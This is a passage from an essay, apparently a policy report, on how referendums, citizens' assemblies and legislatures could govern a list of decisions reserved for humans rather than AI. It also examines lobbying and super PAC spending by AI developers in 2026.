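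The date of a referendum matters because opinion changes with events. In June 2011, three months after the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, Italians voted on a law that would have allowed new nuclear power stations. About 94 per cent voted to repeal it, and turnout reached 55 per cent, the first time in 16 years that an Italian repeal referendum had met the minimum turnout. Voters may have judged the risk correctly, but whoever can choose the date can wait for an accident, or for a week in which an AI system has just done something impressive. Someone who can call repeat votes can also keep holding them until the result changes, as Palau's government did over its nuclear ban.

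Control of information is a milder problem. In Zurich, the government wrote the official explanation for voters, although it opposed both the initiative for a right to digital integrity and the counterproposal that parliament had approved. Parliament's management was to write only the minority opinion (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, *Kantonale Volksinitiative für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität und Gegenvorschlag des Kantonsrates*, 2025). An independent body, or a citizens' assembly that has already studied the matter, could write a more neutral explanation.

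### Votes that leaders call to enlarge their own powers

All these powers are most dangerous in the hands of a leader who wants more power and can call a referendum at will. Such a leader usually calls one only when he expects to win. In January 1978 Chile's dictator, Augusto Pinochet, held a vote asking Chileans to support him against "international aggression". The ballot paper marked the Yes option with the national flag and the No option with a black one. He claimed about three quarters of the vote.

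A leader who loses a referendum can hold another. In December 2007 Venezuelans narrowly rejected a package of constitutional changes from President Hugo Chávez that would have removed the limit on his terms in office. Fourteen months later he held a separate referendum on term limits and won with 55 per cent.

Voters sometimes reject what a government asks for. In 1951 Australia's prime minister, Robert Menzies, asked voters for the power to ban the Communist Party after the High Court had struck down his law against it. Early opinion polls showed large majorities in favour, but the proposal narrowly failed, with 49.4 per cent of the vote. In Chile, Pinochet lost a 1988 vote on whether he should stay in office, after the opposition had won the right to register voters, broadcast on television and monitor the count. The conditions in which Chileans voted mattered more than the referendum itself.

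Hungary shows how a turnout minimum can obstruct a leader. In October 2016 Viktor Orbán's government asked voters whether they wanted the EU to be able to settle non-Hungarians in the country even without parliament's consent. Over 98 per cent of valid votes were No, the answer the government wanted. But opposition parties had called for a boycott or spoiled ballots, and too few people cast valid votes for the result to count. Orbán proposed a constitutional amendment anyway. By then Fidesz had lost its two-thirds majority in by-elections, and the amendment fell two votes short. It passed in 2018, after Orbán had regained a two-thirds majority in parliament.

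If a referendum is to protect a reserved list, the government should have as little choice as possible about when and how to hold it. The law should require a vote for certain changes and set its date. An independent commission should test the question, and several years should pass before anyone can ask it again. A separate vote on each kind of decision would stop a government from hiding an unpopular change among popular ones.

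These safeguards lengthen ballots. Zurich's voters faced ten questions on 30 November 2025, counting the tie-breaks and the two national initiatives. A country with thirty reserved decisions and fast-moving technology could easily have more, and tired voters rely more on the shortcuts that campaigns offer. Zurich's rule for ordinary laws could keep the number down, because it sends a change to the electorate only if enough legislators or citizens object. Under that rule, voters would almost certainly decide whether to remove criminal sentencing from the list, but probably not whether to remove market stall permits.

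## Can randomly selected citizens decide?

A voter who faces ten questions on one Sunday can't study any of them for long. A citizens' assembly gives a small group several days to study one subject. But its conclusions depend a lot on who accepts the invitation, and on the officials or consultants who write the question and choose the speakers.

Several citizens' assemblies have considered AI, including two in 2026. They only gave advice, so the evidence on what a binding assembly would do with a list of decisions closed to AI comes partly from calculation.

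### From 7,000 letters to 40 people

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 and followed the usual steps. The centre, part of a federal technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and everyone on the list received a letter linking to a questionnaire that also asked whether they would attend for four days. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing and available.

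The organisers then held a second draw among those 177. They set targets for age, sex, education and political position, and weighted each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group as close as possible to all the targets. Volunteers from groups that were scarce in the pool had better odds. When someone dropped out, the organisers drew a replacement in the same way, until they had 40 members.

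The members met over two weekends. On the first day they agreed rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI from a professor and questioned two members of the national parliament. On the second day they heard more experts, then split into small groups, where people who would never address a full room are more likely to speak. The groups proposed issues and the whole assembly voted on them, which left eight clusters of issues. On the third day members cut these to five and gave each to a working group. On the last day the groups drafted proposals, and the full assembly debated them, corrected the wording on a large screen and voted on points of disagreement.

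Organisers of citizens' assemblies often look for a text that nearly everyone can accept, so some assemblies end without a vote count. This works for general advice, but an assembly with power over a reserved list would need a formal vote and a stated threshold, because a question like "should AI decide asylum claims?" must be answered yes or no.

### Most people decline

Only 2.5 per cent of the people on the Swiss list offered to take part. A larger share accepted when Belgium's government held a panel on AI in 2024. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) reports 1,170 acceptances from 16,200 letters, or 7.2 per cent. When the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia held an assembly in 2026, 7.5 per cent of those invited applied.

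People who agree to take part differ from those who don't. Among the 734 Swiss who answered the questionnaire, 44 per cent had a university-level education and 11.2 per cent placed themselves on the right of the political scale (8 to 10 out of 10). Among the 177 volunteers, the shares were 49.2 and 6.8 per cent. The second draw overcorrected for education, lowering the university-educated share to 37.5 per cent, but raised the share on the right only to 8.1 per cent. The 734 were themselves unusual, since about nine in ten people on the list never replied.

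Belgium's organisers tried to reduce this bias by aiming half their letters at people in less favourable circumstances, paying each member €320, arranging childcare and offering hotel rooms to people from far away. Even so, 28 of the 60 members had been through higher education, compared with the 25 or so implied by the organisers' target, and ten had not finished upper secondary school, compared with an implied 13.

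A second draw can't correct for something the organisers leave out of their targets, and the most worrying omission is opinion about AI. Suppose 45 per cent of the public wants to open a decision to AI. If 9 per cent of them accept the invitation but only 6 per cent of their opponents do, about 55 per cent of the volunteers will be in favour. Matching the volunteers to the population by age, sex and education would help only to the extent that those traits are correlated with opinion about AI.

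The Swiss questionnaire asked people how they felt about AI, but the organisers did not use the answers as a target when selecting members. An assembly on the reserved list should do so, although the answers can't show what people who never replied think. Compulsory service, as on a criminal jury, would remove more of the bias, but it would also require people to give up several weekends.

### How often would chance decide?

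Even if everyone invited took part, a randomly selected assembly would sometimes have a different majority from the public. Suppose 45 per cent of the public favour opening a decision to AI. An assembly of 100 would contain 45 supporters on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.45 × 0.55), or about 5. A majority needs 51, which is not much more than one standard deviation above the average. The chance of drawing 51 or more supporters is about 13 per cent.

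So roughly one assembly in seven would start with a majority for something most of the public opposes. Parliament can ignore an advisory assembly that seems to have got it wrong. If the assembly's decision is binding, the rules need to make such errors rarer by requiring a larger assembly, a higher threshold or the agreement of a second panel.

| Rule | Chance of a Yes if 45% of the public is in favour | Chance of a Yes if 60% of the public is in favour |
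|---|---|---|
| One assembly of 100, more than half | 13% | 97% |
| One assembly of 500, more than half | 1% | over 99.9% |
| One assembly of 100, two thirds | 0.0008% | 9% |
| Two assemblies of 100, more than half in each | 2% | 95% |

A two-thirds rule cuts the risk to about 1 in 130,000. But it would also stop most proposals that the public supports by 60 to 40, so it favours the existing list just as a two-thirds rule in parliament does. An assembly of 500 avoids that problem but costs much more. Two assemblies of 100 do nearly as well, so adding a second panel seems to be the best value for money.

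Like repeated votes in a legislature, the second panel adds this protection only if it is independent. If the same officials brief both panels with the same slides, one misleading presentation can sway both. A larger assembly does not correct the bias among volunteers. If 55 per cent of volunteers support a proposal that most of the public opposes, an assembly of 100 would show a majority for it about 82 per cent of the time, and an assembly of 1,000 almost always.

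These figures describe an assembly before it deliberates. Members are supposed to change their minds when they learn something, and an informed group may reasonably reach a different view from an uninformed public. That makes the result harder to check, because an outsider who sees 58 votes out of 100 can't tell how many were due to the evidence, the random selection of members or the choice of speakers.

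### What assemblies on AI have recommended

| Assembly | Convened by | Members and length | Decisions reserved for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK People's Panel on AI, 2023 | A campaign group | 11 or 12 people, one week | None |
| Belgium, 2024 | The foreign ministry | 60 people, three weekends | The final decision in medicine |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | A university AI centre | 40 people, two weekends | None by name |
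| Snohomish County, US, 2026 | The county | 29 people, about 40 hours | Decisions on rights or benefits, if made by AI alone |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, 2026 | The state parliament | 78 people, eight days | None reported |

The UK panel met in London during the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Connected by Data, which campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, ran it with a research firm. KCESP, a project partner, says the Sortition Foundation picked twelve members at random, though the closing bulletin thanks eleven by name. Members attended public events around the summit and questioned experts. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists their seven recommendations, which include a global governing body for AI, training for workers and a British system in which citizens make decisions with help from expert roundtables. The members pointed out that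 citizens already make life-changing decisions on juries, but they named no decision that AI should never make. Connected by Data (2024) later took a two-page brief on the recommendations to a technology industry conference, and some members joined discussions about AI in schools.

Belgium's panel had a very broad task. Officials asked it how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities AI carried, and what European governments and companies should concentrate on for the next five years. The members came close to reserving medical decisions for humans. They said AI could inform doctors but should not prescribe drugs or decide on its own, because a person can be held accountable for a mistake. Some members added that AI might make diagnosis more objective. They were more permissive about war, where they could accept a machine making a decision if humans controlled the data that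 went into it and took responsibility for the result. They covered only these two fields because they had no time to discuss the others.

The Belgian panel had little chance to change the AI Act, because EU negotiators had agreed on it in December 2023, two months before the panel first met. In May 2024 its members presented nine messages to the government, EU institutions, companies and civil society, and asked for a proper follow-up. The organisers had described the work as a message to society rather than to politicians alone.

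The Swiss members agreed on the slogan "AI, good servant, bad master". They did not want AI to make decisions in their place, and called for limits on its power to decide on its own. Yet their 20 proposals cover other matters, such as a federal office for AI, a label for human-made work and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The members did not list which decisions legislators should close to AI.

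The assembly in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, had a narrower task and came closest to a usable rule. News reports about local governments' use of ChatGPT had raised questions about transparency, so the county asked residents how its administration should use AI. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, members recommended that AI alone should not make decisions affecting people's rights or benefits. The recommendation resembles Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, and a clerk's routine approval of the AI's decisions might satisfy it. The county council had promised in advance to receive the proposals and respond. It received the report on 8 July 2026 and will decide what to adopt.

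North Rhine-Westphalia's state parliament instead asked its assembly how digital progress and AI could support a self-determined life in old age. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* reports that the assembly proposed a chatbot through which people could get advice on long-term care and submit applications, with local staff to help them. It also wanted more robots in nursing homes. The full parliament is to debate the proposals before a committee takes them up.

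The best evidence for giving assemblies a role comes from Snohomish and from the Belgian discussion of medicine, where ordinary people with a few days' preparation drew sensible distinctions. But no assembly had to weigh a reservation against its drawbacks, such as a longer wait for benefits, and none was asked to remove a decision that the law already reserved. More assemblies may follow, as an Irish parliamentary committee has recommended one on AI policy and ethics, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*.

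### What happened to France's 149 climate proposals

The best-known test of what governments do with such advice is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate. In 2018 a planned rise in fuel tax set off the yellow vest protests. President Emmanuel Macron responded in April 2019 by announcing an assembly of 150 people, drawn by lot, to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". He promised that its proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to a vote in parliament or straight into regulations.

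The members met over seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020, and legal experts helped them turn ideas into draft law. They produced 149 proposals, of which Macron accepted 146 on 29 June 2020. He rejected a lower speed limit on motorways, a 4 per cent levy on large dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution.

Ministers and parliament then cut back many of the accepted proposals. The convention had wanted to end domestic flights wherever a lower-carbon journey took less than four hours, but the law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. The convention had also wanted to ban advertising for highly polluting products, but the law banned advertising for fossil fuels. Macron said in December 2020 that the text of 150 citizens was not the Bible or the Koran.

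Counts of how many proposals survived differ widely. Macron's figure of 146 out of 149, or 98 per cent, covers the proposals he accepted in principle. Ministers later said that about a hundred were wholly or partly under way. In March 2021, before parliament had finished with the climate law, the environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had taken up about 10 per cent unchanged, weakened 37 per cent and rejected the rest. People can also classify the same outcome differently. The government could count the flight ban as adopted, a critic could count it as weakened, and someone who cared mainly about journeys of three to four hours might count it as rejected.

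In February 2021, the members rated the government's response to their proposals at 3.3 out of 10 on average. They rated the chance that its decisions would bring France close to the target at 2.5.

One proposal, to write protection of the environment into Article 1 of the constitution, was supposed to go to a referendum. Both houses of the French parliament first had to approve the same wording. The National Assembly accepted a text saying that France "guarantees" the preservation of the environment. The Senate rejected that verb, and in July 2021 the government dropped the proposal.

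Macron therefore could not keep his promise alone, because parliament may amend or refuse whatever a president sends it. There's a fair argument that it should have this power, since elected members, unlike the 150 citizens, answer for the cost of a policy. The convention also changed French law more than most advisory bodies do. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who designs such assemblies, cites it as a tested process that still lacks a sufficient mandate (Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*).

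A reserved list would be easy to dilute in the same way. An assembly might propose that only a human may dismiss a worker, and parliament might instead pass a law that lets software choose whom to dismiss as long as a human confirms the choice. The government could then report that it had adopted the proposal. To prevent this, the law could require parliament to hold a recorded vote on the assembly's exact wording before considering any other version.

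### Setting values, reviewing conduct

Even a government that keeps its promises has to decide which questions to give an assembly. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks that people tend to lump together as AI governance.

Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept for it. This takes judgement about purposes rather than specialist knowledge, and slow discussion helps. They are poorly suited to working out why an AI system failed, because that usually requires experts to work quickly, and sharing the technical details with a large group could be dangerous. An assembly is also too slow to choose the response to an emergency, but it can decide in advance what officials may do and review afterwards whether they stayed within those limits and followed accepted norms.

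Changing the reserved list is mostly the kind of decision that suits a citizens' assembly. Suppose tests show that officials wrongly refuse 9 in 100 asylum claims and an AI system wrongly refuses 7, but most of the system's errors affect people from one country. Whether to accept fewer errors that are less evenly spread is a question of values, on which an engineer has no special authority.

But members can't judge for themselves whether the figures of 9 and 7 are right, because that is a technical question. If the agency that wants to use the system also ran the tests, it could determine the outcome without making any argument about values. Xiyue's division works only if somebody independent establishes the facts first. It works less well for decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, where the most important evidence is secret.

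A citizens' assembly is too slow to decide on an urgent suspension of the list. If hospitals under attack need an AI system to shut down their networks within seconds, there is no time for 100 people to meet. An assembly could decide beforehand that officials may suspend the human approval rule for 30 days during an attack, and a later assembly could examine how they used that power.

Assemblies are fairly quick for ordinary changes to the list. Belgium's organisers sent invitations on 9 January 2024 and the members approved their text on 21 April, less than four months later. But politicians may take a long time to get an assembly started. North Rhine-Westphalia's parliament voted in January 2025 to hold its assembly and received the recommendations in June 2026.

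Landemore thinks that a worldwide process of this kind might come too late for AI. She would begin with a consultation through the big AI companies' chatbots, which could produce results within months, and follow it with live online discussions and then national and global assemblies. Using the companies' own systems to gather and summarise opinion would give them influence over the result, a danger she partly acknowledges. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), published a few weeks after that plan, Landemore called for a global assembly independent of both AI labs and national governments.

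### Who picks the question and the experts?

Nobody can predict whom a random draw will select, so it is hard to capture an assembly through its membership. The body that commissions the assembly can still influence the result through what it presents to the members. In Belgium, the foreign ministry (FPS Foreign Affairs) organised the panel and chose its theme.

Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, give the most detailed account of how this can happen. They sat in on every weekend of the Belgian panel and of a 2023 European Commission panel on "virtual worlds" (immersive digital environments). The Commission asked the panel's 150 members what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", not whether Europe should develop them. A manager from the carmaker Renault spoke as an expert, and organisers showed a promotional video by the company without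 presenting a critical view. One of the panel's 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation.

The Belgian panel heard from more than 40 experts, mostly researchers, consultants and people from business, but none from trade unions or digital rights groups. The books and films suggested to members included works by Microsoft's president and by the head of its AI division. When the organisers found members too critical of AI in the early sessions, they changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion.

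The choice of speakers may have affected members' views of AI. Over the three weekends, their average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The organisers read this as a sign of how deliberation changes people. They may be right, since people often fear a technology less once they understand it, and the Swiss members also became more favourable. But without a comparison group that heard different speakers, nobody can separate the effect of learning from the effect of who spoke.

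Petit and Oleart conclude that both panels served to build support for existing policy that suits large technology companies. Their evidence about the process is strong, but their conclusion about the results goes a little far, at least for Belgium. Although the organisers limited the discussion, members of the Belgian panel also criticised the power of a few AI companies, suggested a tax on robots and wanted Europe to be able to force offending systems off the market.

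An organiser can have this effect without bad intentions. The EPFL AI Center supplied the main expert for the Swiss assembly, and one of the resulting proposals was for long-term funding of AI research, with EPFL named as an example. Members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They may well have wanted more research anyway, since the earlier survey had found far more trust in universities than in technology companies. But after four days with friendly and competent hosts, they were poorly placed to judge whether a different host would have left them with different priorities.

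The consultants who help to run citizens' panels have interests too. Missions Publiques, which helped to run both panels that Petit and Oleart observed, had lobbied the Commission to hold a panel on technology. A firm that depends on such contracts has a reason not to embarrass the governments that award them.

Jane Suiter, a political scientist who helped to design Ireland's assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that an independent body should set the agenda and the questions. She was talking about consultations that AI developers pay for, but the same should apply when a government commissions an assembly. For a reserved list, the question should also let members reject the use of AI. "Should a human continue to make benefit decisions?" does this, but "How can AI improve benefit decisions?" assumes that AI will be used.

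### A check on officials instead of a second legislature

In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022), the political theorist Samuel Bagg argues that the danger of capture is a reason not to give bodies chosen by lot a general power to make law. Wealthy and organised interests would try to influence any such body that had real power. Its members are amateurs who serve briefly, so they depend on staff and experts to tell them what the options are. The more open-ended the task, the more chances those staff and experts have to steer the outcome.

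Bagg sees a different advantage in random selection. The people chosen have no political career to protect, and nobody could have cultivated them in advance. This is most useful where elected politicians or officials have a conflict of interest, such as over election rules or misconduct in office. He would have randomly selected citizens oversee those in power, on questions narrow enough for opposing sides to argue in front of the citizens as they would in front of a jury.

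Removing a decision from the reserved list fits this description well. A government that expects to save money by letting AI decide benefit claims is a poor judge of whether claimants will be safe. The agency could argue for the change, claimants' organisations could respond, and each side could choose its own experts and question the other's. Members would then vote on that one removal. They would not have to design an AI policy, and a biased organiser would have less room to steer them.

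The drawback of Bagg's approach is that a body that only reviews other people's proposals can't make its own. If politicians never propose closing dismissals to AI, a jury that only reviews proposed removals will never discuss it. Landemore wants assemblies so that the public can say what AI should never do. The record so far gives Bagg some support, because the assemblies with open questions mostly produced general hopes that a government could praise and set aside. But Snohomish's residents proposed a reservation of their own once the county gave them a specific enough subject.

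An oversight jury would also have to be much larger than a twelve-person trial jury. If 45 per cent of the public supported a proposal, a majority of twelve randomly selected citizens would still support it about 26 per cent of the time, which is too often for a vote that could open criminal sentencing to AI.

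## How far can AI developers' money and lobbying move each body?

Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, legislators need money for election campaigns, and a referendum involves a campaign too. How much an AI developer would have to spend to change the list of decisions closed to AI also depends on how many people it must win over, which the amendment rule sets.

### What a lobby has to buy

Suppose a chamber has 300 members, everyone votes, and the developers who want AI to make more decisions already have 120 friends there.

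| The lobby's aim | Rule for changing the list | Votes it needs | Votes it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a reserved decision | More than half | 151 | 31 |
| Remove a reserved decision | Two thirds | 200 | 80 |
| Block an addition | More than half | 150 | 30 |
| Block an addition | Two thirds | 101 | None |

A two-thirds rule more than doubles the number of votes the lobby must win to remove a decision from the list, but it also lets the lobby block every addition without persuading anyone. Most new uses of AI start out open, so a developer with new products to sell may have more to lose from additions than to gain from removals, in which case it would prefer a two-thirds rule.

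Requiring repeated votes has a similar effect, because the lobby must win every vote to remove a decision from the list but only one to block an addition. If it has a 30 per cent chance of blocking an addition at each vote, and the votes are independent, it has a 51 per cent chance of blocking it over two votes.

### Why a lobby may pay for votes it doesn't need

Tim Groseclose and James Snyder showed in *Buying Supermajorities* (1996) why a lobby that lacks 31 votes might pay for a 32nd. In their model, a lobby that wants change makes its offers first. An opponent who wants to keep the existing law sees those offers and then tries to win back just enough votes to defeat the change, starting with the cheapest. "Buying" covers anything a legislator values, such as campaign money or a new office in her district, and needn't involve a bribe.

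In the 300-seat chamber, suppose the lobby wants to open a decision to AI and a trade union would spend up to $10 million to keep it reserved for humans. The lobby has 120 supporters whom nobody can sway. The other 180 members slightly dislike the change, and each wants at least $100,000 worth of favours to vote for it. If the lobby wins exactly 31 of them, the union can defeat the change by winning back one, so the lobby has to give each of the 31 enough that $10 million won't win them back. If the lobby wins more than 31, the union has to win back more than one and must split its $10 million among them.

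| Extra votes the lobby wins | Votes the union must win back | Lobby's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1 | $313 million |
| 40 | 10 | $44 million |
| 85 | 55 | $24 million |
| 180 | 150 | $30 million |

Winning *n* extra votes costs *n* × (10/(*n* − 30) + 0.1) million dollars. The total is lowest at about 85 votes, well over twice the number the lobby lacks. Beyond that, overcoming more people's reluctance costs more than the extra votes save.

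Under a two-thirds rule, the cheapest winning offer is about $36 million, half as much again as under an ordinary majority. If no union or other opponent is ready to spend money against it, the lobby only has to pay for the votes it lacks, which costs $3.1 million under an ordinary majority and $8 million under two thirds. In this example, a well-funded opponent protects the list far better than a higher threshold does. The figures are invented, but they suggest that public money for claimants' or patients' organisations could protect the list better than raising the threshold by several percentage points.

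The model rests on the assumption that favours change votes, which is doubtful. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite of the expected effect. If money does influence a legislature, it probably does so less directly, by changing who gets elected, frightening sitting members or getting donors a meeting.

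### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The US congressional elections of November 2026 were the first large test of AI developers' political spending. AI investors and executives gave mainly to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with a candidate. Of the two main networks, Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife. The other network, Public First, which Anthropic supports, wants stronger safeguards. AI developers are therefore not a single lobby, and they might well spend against each other over some entries on the list of decisions closed to AI.

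News reports often combined this money with a much larger sum from the cryptocurrency industry. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the two industries' spending at $250 million, of which $170 million came from crypto. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites White's tracker and reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

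More than a quarter of the AI money went into the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York State's law on advanced AI. Groups on the safety side spent between $15 million and $19 million for him, according to different estimates. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 per cent of the vote with the help of $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. But Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

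After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated from federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) lists close races called by 4 November, including nine with AI money. The table leaves out what crypto groups spent in the same races.

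| Race | AI money | Spender | Did the spender's side win in November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future | No |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | No |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Public First | No |
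| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | No |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Leading the Future | No |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | No |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Mainly Alliance for a Better Future | No |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Public First | Yes |
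| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Public First | Yes |

Some evidence suggests that AI money may be useless, or even harmful to the candidate who gets it. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the spending clearly wasn't working. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Brockman had by then decided not to give all of the $50 million he and his wife had promised. Graham's opponent had used the industry's support against her, calling her "Data Center Darline".

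But Democrats won almost everywhere that year, and nearly all the candidates in the table backed by AI money were Republicans. A candidate who lost by four points might have lost by six without the advertisements. Most of the sums were also small for a Senate race. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted 13 strong supporters of AI among the 15 House Republicans who lost, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also strong supporters. Voters were in a hostile mood, and on the same day they sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Those measures were more about noise, water and electricity than about whether a person or an AI should decide a benefit claim.

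A developer that needs 31 more sympathetic legislators therefore can't count on electing them, but it might still frighten some who are already in office. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PAC spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator who has watched a colleague face $8 million of hostile advertising may decide to put off a bill on automated dismissals, and that delay wouldn't appear in a count of the industry's victories. The signal was weaker by the end of 2026. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had written an AI transparency bill in Utah, won election to the state senate while attacking AI money.

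Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly for candidates who were going to win anyway. Backing sure winners earns the gratitude of people who will be in office, and it makes a super PAC look stronger than it is. Fairshake, the main crypto network, advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent, but White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

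### Getting a seat at the table

Political scientists have better evidence that money buys access. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its local members who had donated to campaigns. In a random share of the requests, the group revealed that the attendees were donors, and senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often for those meetings.

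AI developers can influence a law through access to lawmakers, without changing who the lawmakers are. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, which requires AI companies to protect young users of chatbots and holds them liable if they fail to take reasonable measures. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an OpenAI vice president worked on the bill with the legislators who wrote it, and that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part. Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the duties on the ground that it doesn't allow users under 18. *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026) reports that Altman also tried to speak with Newsom shortly before the legislature passed the bill.

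Some of this lobbying is useful, because legislators who want to reserve a decision for humans need to know how the software works, and its developers know this best. But the people whom the reservation protects seldom get the same hearing. Small exceptions also attract little attention. Developers who fail to get a whole entry deleted might still open some of its decisions to AI through a clause that, for instance, lets AI dismiss workers "during a probationary period".

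Access was also the main route in the EU, where companies can't fund campaigns through anything like a super PAC. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, published a letter in July 2025 asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. But in November the Commission proposed pausing the high-risk rules, and the 2026 amendment delayed them by sixteen months for the uses listed in Annex III. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl meanwhile calculated from the EU's lobbying register that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, up from €113 million two years earlier.

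The timing suggests influence but doesn't prove it, since the technical standards really were late. The companies got most of the delay they asked for, although the list of prohibitions grew. Lobbyists seem to do best on matters like start dates and exceptions, which sound technical and which few voters follow.

A lobby that cannot win in one body may try to move the decision to another. Stan (2026) points out in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that Brockman was funding a campaign for federal law to override state AI laws while OpenAI was negotiating with the states. An ordinary federal law could override California's list of reserved decisions, however high a threshold the state set for removing one.

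### OpenAI's ballot measure in California

In California, a company can also write a law and put it to the voters. OpenAI set out to do this in December 2025 with a proposed law about children and chatbots.

Two months earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have kept companion chatbots away from minors unless companies could show the chatbots were safe. Common Sense Media, the children's charity behind the bill, blamed "a relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) and proposed a ballot initiative with similar protections. OpenAI responded with an initiative that mostly repeated existing law. Under the terms of each, if both passed, only the one with more votes would take effect. A mild measure with a large advertising budget could therefore have cancelled a strict one that most voters had approved.

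On 9 January 2026 the two sponsors announced a merged text, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. MEXC reported that OpenAI planned to contribute at least $10 million. The new text required companies to estimate users' ages and pay for independent audits, and it banned advertising targeted at children. It dropped Common Sense Media's ban on letting minors use chatbots capable of erotic talk, and a clause that would have let families sue large AI companies.

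The filed text of the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) amends a chapter of California's Business and Professions Code, so the measure would change ordinary state law, as Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* reported. The signature target of 546,651 in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* is also the one for a statute; a constitutional amendment would have needed 874,641. CalMatters wrongly reported that the measure would amend the state constitution, and quoted State Senator Steve Padilla's objection that this would set an unnecessarily high bar for later revision.

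Padilla still had a point, because a law that Californians pass by initiative is harder to change than one their legislators pass. The state constitution forbids the legislature to amend such a law without another public vote, unless the initiative allows it. The last section of the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* would have allowed amendments by a two-thirds vote of each house with the governor's signature, if they were "consistent with and further the purposes of the measure". It also kept the rule that a rival measure with fewer votes would be void.

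Under these clauses, a later legislature could not have weakened the law in the industry's favour. But even strengthening it would have required a two-thirds vote. The Democrats, who held three quarters of both houses, could have reached that, but a company could have gone to court to argue that a tougher rule did not further the measure's stated purposes, one of which was to encourage innovation. John Bennett, of the technology policy group CITED, told LAist that legislators couldn't "just come back and change this in a year or two" if new dangers appeared.

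Uber, Lyft and other companies had used the same method far more aggressively in 2020. They spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, which let them treat drivers as contractors rather than employees. Labour unions and other opponents spent roughly a tenth of that. The measure passed with 58.6 per cent of the vote. Its text allows the legislature to amend it only by a seven-eighths vote of each house, and again only to further its purposes.

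| Kind of law | Votes needed in the Assembly (80 members) | Votes needed in the Senate (40 members) | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | 41 | 21 | 20 senators |
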